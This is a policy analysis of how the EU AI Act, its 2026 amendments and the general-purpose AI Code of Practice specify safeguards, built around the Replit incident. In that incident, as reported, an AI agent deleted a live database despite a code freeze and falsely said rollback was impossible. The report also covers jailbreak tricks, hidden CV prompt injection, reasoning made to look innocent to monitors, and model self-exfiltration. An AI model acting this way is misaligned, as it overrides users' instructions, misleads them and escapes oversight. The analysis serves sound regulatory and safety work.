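# How laws and voluntary commitments specify AI safeguards, and whether they tell strong safeguards from weak ones

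## Kinds of AI safeguard and kinds of rule

AI safeguards are measures meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Developers screen what users send and what models produce, restrict what a model can access, monitor how people use it, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Laws, government contracts, company policies and joint industry pledges call for safeguards. These include behaviors trained into a model, which can fail, and limits built around the model, which work regardless of what the model does, unless the limits themselves fail. How much protection a document provides depends on which kind it requires.

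An incident in July 2025 shows how much the difference can matter. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an AI agent (a model that runs commands as well as producing text) builds it. Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, meaning that nobody was to change the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which, Fortune (2025) reported, held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent's messages also stated, falsely, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's side, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

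All those warnings were text that the model processed with the rest of its input. The agent's session had direct access to the live database, because Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and real customers, so any delete command the model issued would run. If the session had held no credentials for the live database, the same command would have returned an error. The agent's message attributing the deletion to panic is a poor guide to the cause. Navneet and Chandra (2025) warn in *Rethinking Autonomy* that such human-sounding output can mislead developers, and they list excessive permissions and poor separation of environments among the failures.

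Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production (live) database and can access only a read-only copy of it.

### What each kind of safeguard depends on

A usage policy is the part of a developer's terms that forbids certain uses, such as writing malware. It depends on users choosing to comply, but people intent on harm will ignore it, and even honest users may never read it. The developer can close the accounts of violators it notices.

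Behavioural safeguards work by shaping how the model behaves. Some are instructions, such as Lemkin's instructions in capital letters or the system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation. Others come from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, uses both methods.

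All this depends on the model applying its training to situations the developers did not foresee, and it often doesn't. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a cat-and-mouse game in which developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, while attackers keep finding new failures. People have got forbidden answers out of models by writing in Morse code or Swahili, or by splitting a question about hot-wiring a car into two innocent questions about ignition switches. Current models resist most of these tricks, but one crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Training can also fail without an attacker, as it did in the Replit case.

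Training makes models more likely to avoid destructive actions. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI covers training the model to avoid destroying data separately from the limits built into the product around the model. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the card, scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 to 0.88 over five successive models. That is a large gain, but safeguards outside the model are still needed for the remaining failures.

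A filter sits outside the model and blocks what it identifies as harmful. Some filters screen text going into or out of the model, and others screen its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an action filter for the company's coding agent. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive steps such as mass file deletion. A flagged action does not run, whatever the agent tries next. But the filter depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the classifier can block harmless actions or allow destructive ones.

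Hard limits, such as a missing permission, a missing network connection or a sandbox (a closed-off environment in which an agent can touch only certain files), don't judge content, so they stop harmful and harmless actions alike. They work only if someone has drawn the boundary in the right place and left it switched on. Replit's new boundary does not fully separate the agent's changes from the live database. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies to the live database any structural changes the agent made in development, which can include deleted tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so protection on this route depends on the user's attention.

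Switching the limit off is probably the more common failure, because hard limits are inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sandbox is no use for a task in which the system has to act on the outside world. So products ship with a way to turn the limit off. In July 2026 users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a run of deletions much like Lemkin's; one lost nearly every file on a Mac, another a production database. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found that every reported case had happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox. These are public complaints collected on a personal blog, and nobody knows how many people used the agent in each mode, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They do fit the obvious explanation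 that the model made the same sort of mistake everywhere and only some users had given it enough access to do damage.

Monitoring means watching what a model or its users do in order to detect harm. Developers log conversations, look for patterns of misuse, and read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitoring doesn't prevent harm by itself. A perfect log of Lemkin's session would have recorded the deletion without stopping it. Monitoring protects people only if an alarm triggers a block or brings in a person soon enough to prevent or limit the harm, and it fails when the signs are hard to read. Bengio and colleagues note that a model rewarded in training for innocent-looking reasoning can learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it does next.

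Human approval of each action combines watching with blocking, and its weakness is the human. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and they get tired of approving prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were likely for routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic took it as a sign of habit. For several of its plans, it made auto mode the default, which replaces the prompts with a classifier. It reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product and wants it to run for longer without interruption, but the comparison is still a reason not to assume that human approval is automatically the stronger control.

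### Why the scale has more than two steps

Safeguards outside the model are not always reliable. A filter counts as technical enforcement, meaning a measure outside the model that blocks an action whatever the model tries, but it works only with some probability. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, reported in gu-log (2026), adding a second stage to the classifier cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that slipped through from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of just 52 real examples. Whoever sets up a filter has to trade one kind of error against the other.

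Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in one session out of 1,000, and the filter misses 17% of such attempts. The harm then gets through about once in 6,000 sessions. If the agent instead lacks the permission for that particular action, the rate is zero until somebody grants the permission or finds a way round it. The filter's estimated rate also holds only for accidents that resemble the test cases. An attacker who has found a wording that fools both the model and the filter can reuse it, so the miss rate for that attacker is close to 100%.

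In this report, enforcement strength means how reliably a safeguard holds when the model or a user tries to get around it. Usage policies are the weakest kind of safeguard and well-designed hard limits are the strongest. Training and filters fall somewhere in between, depending on how good they are and who is trying to get around them. Developers usually combine several kinds so that one catches what another misses. How well the strength of the whole combination can be measured is disputed.

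### Three ways to write a rule

Regulators of pipelines, meat plants and large buildings have long had to decide how precisely to specify what they want. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world.

A prescriptive rule requires firms to take a specific measure. One example in Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, is an order to install a particular type of valve. This makes clear what the firm must buy and what the inspector must look for. But the valve may suit some plants badly, and the rule leaves firms little room to switch when a better one becomes available. For coding agents, a prescriptive rule might require keeping the credentials for live databases out of the agent's session.

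A performance-based rule names the result and leaves the method open. For example, a building owner must show that everyone inside can get out within a set time, but can choose wider stairs or better drills to achieve it. An inspector can check by timing an evacuation. This works when someone can measure the result, though Coglianese warns that firms may prepare for the test and neglect the underlying danger. For coding agents, the rule might require that the agent change no live records in 1,000 trial sessions under a code freeze.

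A management-based rule requires a firm to run a process for finding and controlling its own risks. American meat and poultry plants work under such a rule. Each plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing, picks the points at which it can control them, sets its own limit for each point, and writes down how it will check and what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. The government does not choose the limits and need not approve the plan in advance. An equivalent rule for coding agents would require the company to assess the risk of data loss and adopt suitable measures against it.

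Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that this third approach suits AI best. They say AI has too many uses and changes too fast for regulators, who know less about it than developers do, to choose the right measures in advance. In their example, a ban on using race as a variable would not end discrimination, because a model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes. Management-based rules have had some success elsewhere. Toxic air pollution was lower in states that required prevention planning, and foodborne illnesses fell after the food-safety rules came in. Coglianese and Crum see the EU AI Act as largely management-based too, with some outright bans. They also accept that a regulator can combine approaches, for instance by requiring a chatbot to point users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line.

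The kind of rule does not determine how strong the safeguard must be. In the last example above, the rule is prescriptive but the safeguard it names is behavioural, so a rule can specify a weak measure exactly. A rule can also force a strong measure without naming one. Coglianese observes that when only one method can achieve a required result, a rule about results leaves no more freedom than a rule about methods. For example, if the law required that an agent never alter live data, under any instructions, a company would more or less have to withhold the permission to do so.

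The effectiveness of management-based rules depends heavily on how compliance is checked. Federal inspectors at a meat plant may read its plan and records and take samples of the meat, and a plant that ships contaminated food has broken the rule even if its paperwork is good. AI has few comparable checks so far. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous abilities companies test for and what safeguards follow.

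### Two meanings of enforcement

Writing about AI rules constantly uses "enforce" in two senses, often in the same paragraph. It can mean preventing a violation or penalising one. When SaaStr complained that "enforcing" a true code freeze was impossible on Replit, it meant that nothing in the software would stop a change from going through. A lawyer might take the complaint to mean that nobody could have penalised Replit for breaking a freeze. A rule can be enforced in either sense without the other.

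Legal enforcement is what an authority can do to a company that breaks a rule, such as investigate it, fine it or order a product off the market. Enforcement strength is how firmly a safeguard restricts the model. A statute with enormous fines may require only a written policy. The fines give the company a strong reason to write the policy, but the model is no more restricted than before. A firmer safeguard can also follow customer pressure, as when Replit removed its agent's write access to live data after a customer complained in public. Heavy penalties can push a cautious company toward stronger safeguards when the rule is vague, but predicting this means guessing how the company's lawyers will read the rule.

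### Four questions for any instrument

The same four questions apply to a statute, a contract, a company policy or a pledge:

1. **What does it name?** It may name a measure, a result or a process. It may also rest on an open-ended term such as "appropriate" or "adequate", which leaves the required level to somebody's later judgement.
2. **Does it rank kinds of safeguard?** Where a text lists training, filters and access limits as alternatives of equal standing, a company can pick whichever is cheapest.
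3. **Who checks, and do they inspect documents or test the safeguard?** Reading a policy that denies the agent access to live data is one kind of check. Telling the agent to delete a live record, and seeing what happens, is another.
4. **Could refusal training alone satisfy it?** If a company could comply by training its agent to respect a code freeze, with the live credentials still in the agent's session, then a setup like the one that lost Lemkin's database would pass.

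## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, sets separate rules for general-purpose models, and keeps its most detailed safeguard requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Those requirements fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, because amendments adopted in July 2026 moved the first deadline to December 2027.

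A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, where a failure could hurt someone. Or its intended purpose may fall within one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and policing. Both routes depend on what the system is for, not how much access it has. A program that ranks CVs is therefore high-risk even if it has access to nothing else, while Lemkin's coding agent, which had write access to a live database, probably is not.

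Annex III has an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision. In the worked examples in the European Commission's *Employment*, a tool that schedules interviews is exempt, but a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking. Having a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for the exception, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *High risk AI systems*.

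### The order of measures in Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The rule is mostly management-based, because it has the provider identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, choose measures and keep reviewing them. But paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". For risks it cannot eliminate, it must then add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. Last, it must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

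EU machinery law has used much the same order for years. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to design out hazards as far as possible, then add protective measures against those that remain, then warn users about any that are left. For a metal press, this means first making the opening too narrow for a hand, then adding a guard that stops the press when somebody reaches in, and only then adding a warning label. Workplace safety has a longer version called the hierarchy of controls. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health lists five levels, from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as guards, administrative controls such as training and warning signs, and protective equipment. Measures near the bottom are less effective because they depend on people doing the right thing every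 time, even when they are tired or careless.

Under Article 9(5), a provider can't deal with a risk by adding a paragraph to the manual if a feasible design change would have removed it. The wording is a little looser than in the Machinery Directive, which requires manufacturers to apply its principles "in the order given". In Article 9, the order follows only from the phrase about risks that cannot be eliminated. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", as the directive does, but lawmakers changed this to "as far as technically feasible".

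The word "design" creates a bigger difficulty. Redesigning a press changes what it can physically do. An AI developer can remove a permission, which changes what a model is able to do, or train the model, which changes what it tends to do. Both happen during "design and development", so a provider can claim that refusal training belongs on Article 9's first step. A filter outside the model seems more like the guard on the press, which belongs on the second step. On this reading, Article 9 would rank a behavioural safeguard above technical enforcement, even though refusal training is much like training a worker, which the hierarchy of controls ranks fourth out of five.

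Paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce risk as far as is technically feasible, so a provider that has trained its model to refuse, but could also withhold the permission, has more to do. That seems the better reading, but other parts of Article 9 give the provider some room to argue against it. The article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures, and accepts the remaining risk once it "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't say who makes that judgment, but at first it will be the provider. No court has chosen between the readings, because the rule does not yet apply.

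The Act is also unclear about how well the measures must hold up against users who try to get around them. Paragraph 2 requires the provider to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it requires measures for the risks identified under a different point, which covers only use for the intended purpose. Paragraph 5 then refers to the risks under paragraph 2 as a whole, which would include misuse. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft technical standard written to support the Act, notes that foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", so a provider following it could not ignore deliberate attempts to trick the system.

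Article 9's testing rules come closest to measuring enforcement strength. Providers must test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results, though they still choose it themselves. The draft standard requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control" would be the natural place to specify where refusal training belongs.

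### Logging, oversight and robustness

Article 12 covers logging, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of their clauses require a feature that an inspector could check for, while others depend almost entirely on open-ended terms. The table includes Article 9 for comparison.

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves to judgement | Could refusal training alone meet it? |
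|---|---|---|---|
| 9(5) | Risk reduction by design, then controls, then information | "technically feasible", "adequate", "acceptable" | Arguably |
| 9(8) | Tests before release, with thresholds fixed in advance | Thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" | No, though a trained model might pass the tests |
| 12(1) | Automatic event logging | Which events matter | No |
| 14(4)(e) | A stop button or similar procedure | "as appropriate and proportionate" | No |
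| 14(5) | Two people confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it | Exemption where the law considers this "disproportionate" | No |
| 15(3) | Accuracy levels stated in the instructions | No minimum level | No |
| 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults | "as resilient as possible" | Arguably |
| 15(5) | Resilience to attack | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Arguably |

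The logging rule is the firmest. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and training can't make up for a missing log. But logging is a form of monitoring, so it doesn't prevent anything by itself. The article lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. For other systems, the provider works out which events are relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the product after sale.

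The stop button in the European Commission's *Article 14* helps with faults that develop slowly or keep repeating, but it is little use against a single action that finishes before anyone looks, such as deleting a database. The article requires a stop button only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that its system doesn't need one.

Paragraph 3 of Article 14 probably matters more in practice. It allows oversight through measures the provider builds into the system, measures the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, or both. A provider can therefore use either a lock in the software or a line in the instructions telling staff to check each case, and Article 14 gives no priority to the lock.

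The Act's rule for remote biometric identification is much stricter. If a system identifies someone by their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, fields that include many of the most likely users. Still, the clause explicitly requires approval before action, and the Act has no equivalent for decisions about jobs or loans.

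Article 15 is the vaguest of the three. It calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and backup or fail-safe plans are optional ways to achieve robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. For example, if a job applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the model to rank it first, the provider must have measures against such inputs "where appropriate". It could train the model to ignore hidden instructions, or it could strip out invisible text before the model receives the file, and nothing in Article 15 ranks the second above the first. The clause on attacks also covers only "unauthorised third parties". A recruiter who gets the system to ignore its instructions is an authorised user,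 so that case falls under Article 9, whose treatment of misuse is unclear.

### Two versions of a hiring tool

A tool that scores job applicants and emails the unsuccessful ones could be built in two ways. In the first version, the system prompt instructs the model to refer every rejection to a recruiter and wait for a reply, but the model can send email without one. In the second, the mail system blocks each rejection until a recruiter has approved it, and the model cannot create an approval. Both versions are high-risk under the Act because they score applicants.

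If an employer rejects 18,000 applicants a year, and in tests the first version skips the recruiter once in every 1,000 rejections, about 18 people a year would be rejected without anyone reviewing the decision. With the second version, this would happen only if the approval step failed.

On the strict reading of Article 9, the provider of the first version must build an approval step, since it can hardly deny that ordinary software is technically feasible. Its best defence would be that the prompt is part of the design, that it set a limit of one failure in 500 before testing, and that the system failed half as often as that. An authority might find one in 500 far too lax for decisions about people's livelihoods, but it would have to argue from words like "acceptable", because the Act contains no figure.

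The result under Article 14 is less certain. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation". In the 18 cases, the output reached the applicant before the recruiter could disregard it. The provider would reply that the recruiter could still reverse the decision by writing to the applicant again, though this depends on somebody noticing. The provider could also drop the prompt and instruct customers to review every rejection themselves, since Article 14(3) allows it to leave oversight measures to the deployer. It would still have to show that people can oversee the system effectively.

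The second version does better under both articles, but it could still fail. A recruiter with 300 rejections waiting may approve them all without reading them. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, but awareness is a weak remedy for a long queue. The lock also doesn't cover ranking. If the tool ranks someone 4,000th and recruiters open only the top 50 files, that person has lost out without the tool sending any email. In one of the European Commission's examples, a background-check tool flags candidates, who may then drop out of the process before a caseworker reads their file, even though human review is formally part of it. For the lock to be effective, a provider would have to apply it to the shortlist as well.

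### Who checks, and against what

Hiring tools fall under point 4 of Annex III. For systems under points 2 to 8, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires the provider to assess its own system, without an outside body. *Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. The documentation should include results from the tests that Article 9 requires. But before the product goes on sale, nobody outside the company has to read the documentation or test whether a recruiter would catch a mistaken rejection.

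Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission where those exist. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. If it finds the provider's tests inadequate, it can run its own. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for that product, with the Act's requirements added. The Commission can move hiring tools and the other self-assessed systems to outside assessment without a new law.

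After a product is on sale, national authorities can investigate it, order corrections or take it off the market. Breaches of the high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the system. Authorities can use these powers to test whether a safeguard works, but only once people are using the product.

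Much of this depends on harmonised standards, technical documents meant to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements an engineer can follow. The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard, and that those it cites in the EU's Official Journal give a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. So if a prompt were sufficient under the cited standard on human oversight, the prompt-only hiring tool would be presumed to meet the oversight requirement.

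The standards have been delayed from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in public consultation can skip the final vote, with comments from the consultation held over for the next version. This saves time, but gaps found during the consultation may remain in the first edition.

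CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. It covers quality management systems, meaning how a company organises its compliance work, so it doesn't answer the question about the hiring tool. That month, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body Portail Qualité, listed the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as still in development. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027.

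### The 2026 delay

The missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities were two of the main reasons for the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. According to National Law Review, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

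A hiring tool that goes on sale before December 2027 does not have to meet the requirements until its provider significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The prompt-only tool could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting them. Software companies update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on which updates count as significant.

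The omnibus also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. AI in a metal press, for example, will then be covered by machinery law, which already has the stricter version of the ranking.

### The ban on intimate images

The omnibus also adds a ban that applies from 2 December 2026, much earlier than the high-risk rules. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Providers that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical modification, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate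 technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The requirement to "reliably prevent" addresses enforcement strength more directly than anything in Articles 9, 14 or 15. The omnibus's recitals, which guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves, list measures that could count, including refusal training, data cleaning, safe prompt design, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The list doesn't rank behavioural safeguards, technical enforcement and monitoring against each other, and a usage restriction might be no more than a line in the terms of service.

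The recital does add a test for whether the measures are adequate. They must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. "Sufficiently reduce" is less demanding than "reliably prevent", and a provider will surely prefer it. Even so, relying on refusal training alone would be risky. Tens of thousands of recorded attacks have succeeded against language models trained to refuse, and if competitors also filter every image before the user receives it, a provider that doesn't will struggle to claim that its measures match the state of the art.

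Filters are harder to rely on when people can download the model, because someone running an image generator at home can leave the filter out. Data cleaning here would mean removing explicit images before training. Its effects remain in the downloaded copy, and of the listed measures it comes closest to designing the hazard out. Under the recital, corrective measures should take account of how the provider releases the system, including open-source releases. But the amendment doesn't define "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether a provider would still be responsible after a user deletes a few lines of filter code.

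## The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. While the high-risk rules apply based on what a system is for, the strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on how capable the model is. They fall on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

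The AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 doesn't name any measure except testing or state how far a provider must reduce a risk. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and to try design changes before warnings. Article 55 has neither rule. On its wording alone, almost any measure that reduced a systemic risk would "mitigate" it.

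### The legal standing of the Code of Practice

The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out ten safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

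The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A company that does not sign it still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Following the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could find that a company had kept every commitment and still breached Article 55. A company that breaks a commitment hasn't automatically broken the law, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance and has to find another.

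The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety and security commitments don't affect them yet. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all known for releasing models that anyone can download, are not on the list.

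### Safety measures and security measures

The chapter treats safety and security measures separately. Safety measures limit harm from a model's behaviour or from how people use it. Security measures protect the model itself, mainly by keeping people from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Measure 5.1 requires safety measures that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The two kinds of pressure it mentions are jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving forbidden answers) and fine-tuning attacks (training the model further to remove its refusals). The measure refers directly to enforcement strength, and more clearly than anything in the high-risk rules' article on robustness, but it gives no figure for what counts as "sufficiently" robust.

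The chapter gives eight examples of safeguards. A provider can clean the training data, filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or stage access, for instance by starting with vetted users. It can also offer tools that help others reduce the risks, use techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour, or support safe interaction between AI agents. The last example covers emerging methods, such as ways to make a model's written reasoning easier to inspect. The chapter doesn't rank the examples, so refusal training has the same standing as a filter that blocks the answer.

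The glossary narrows the choice a little by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for reducing the risk, whether through best practice or something more advanced. A recital adds that providers will often need at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. But the glossary defines best practice by what providers accept as best, so a measure that no company has adopted is unlikely to count as best practice.

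The security commitments are much more specific than Measure 5.1. Under Measure 6.1, each provider must set a Security Goal specifying which attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. An inspector could test the defences by hiring such a team. Measure 5.1 doesn't describe any attacker, so "sufficiently robust" could mean robust against a casual user or against a trained chemist who spends a year on the attack.

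Appendix 4 then lists the defences. Providers must encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated chip. They must require multi-factor authentication, and check at least every six months which people and programs have access. They must put sandboxes around their models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Most of these measures are enforced technically. The appendix also includes weaker ones, such as a policy on USB sticks and staff training on insider threats, so a measure isn't necessarily strong because it is listed.

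| | Safety measures | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Where they appear | Measure 5.1 | Measures 6.1 and 6.2, Appendix 4 |
| Attacker to withstand | None described | Insiders, and a skilled team with up to €1 million |
| What the text lists | Eight unranked examples | Specific measures, each tied to an objective |
| Freedom to depart from the list | Any "appropriate" measure | A substitute that achieves the same objective |
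| Exemption for weaker models | No | Yes, if a more capable model is free to download |
| Could refusal training alone meet it? | Arguably | No |

The difference arises partly because computer security is an old field with established methods. The chapter's recitals describe finding the most effective ways to make these models safe and secure as "an evolving challenge", and a fixed list of safety measures might soon have been out of date. Companies also have commercial reasons to guard their models' weights, so they had less cause to resist precise rules on security.

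### The equivalence clause and the exemption

Measure 6.2 lets a provider replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. The provider must justify the change in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The wording of each objective determines how much freedom this gives. For encryption, the objective is "prevention of unauthorised access" to the weights in storage and transit. Training a model differently can't achieve that, because a thief can copy an unencrypted file regardless of how the model behaves. For sandboxes, the objective is only "reduction of the risk of model self-exfiltration", and a provider could claim that training its model not to copy itself also reduces that risk.

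That argument would probably fail, because the provider must still meet its Security Goal, and the glossary includes hostile AI models among the insiders that goal has to cover. It would be odd to defend against a model by relying on that same model's good conduct. But the text doesn't rule the argument out, and a company whose researchers find sandboxes slow and inconvenient has a reason to try it.

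The security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, but less sense for sandboxes, because a weaker model can still damage the systems around it. The chapter doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. Article 55's own cybersecurity duty has no such exemption, although a provider that relies on the Code would surely cite the Code's.

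### Two companies under the same list

Suppose two companies each sell access to a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Company A's only safeguard is training its model to refuse such requests. Company B trains its model the same way, but also screens every answer with a filter and sells access only to customers it has vetted. Company A uses one of the eight examples in Measure 5.1 and Company B uses three. The list allows both approaches because it doesn't require any particular number.

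The difference has to come from other parts of the chapter. Under Appendix 3.3, providers must test how well their safety measures work, including when people try to get around them. The more a provider's case depends on a specific measure, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. Company A's whole case depends on refusal training, so it has to test that training especially thoroughly.

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of each model. Company A's model gives the instructions 40 times. Company B's model also gives them 40 times, but its filter stops 36 of those answers, so only four reach the testers.

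The chapter sets no pass mark for these results. Under Measure 4.1, each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and adds a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling its safeguards. If Company A set its limit at 50 successful attempts per 1,000, it would pass with 40. If it added a margin to allow for attackers soon succeeding 50% more often, it would have to count 60 and would fail. With the same limit and margin, Company B would count six and pass. But Company A chooses both its limit and its margin, and the main constraint is that they must be "appropriate".

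It also chooses what to count. A failure rate of 4% per attempt sounds low, but it gives someone who makes 50 attempts about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is about 18% against Company B, whose vetting also keeps most attackers from trying. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they don't account for attackers who reuse a wording that works.

Providers must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and state in their safety framework which safeguards each tier would need. Refusal training may be a reasonable precaution for a model that can barely improve on a textbook. Company A's best defence might have been that its model is not dangerous enough to need more, but in this example the model could help an untrained person build a weapon.

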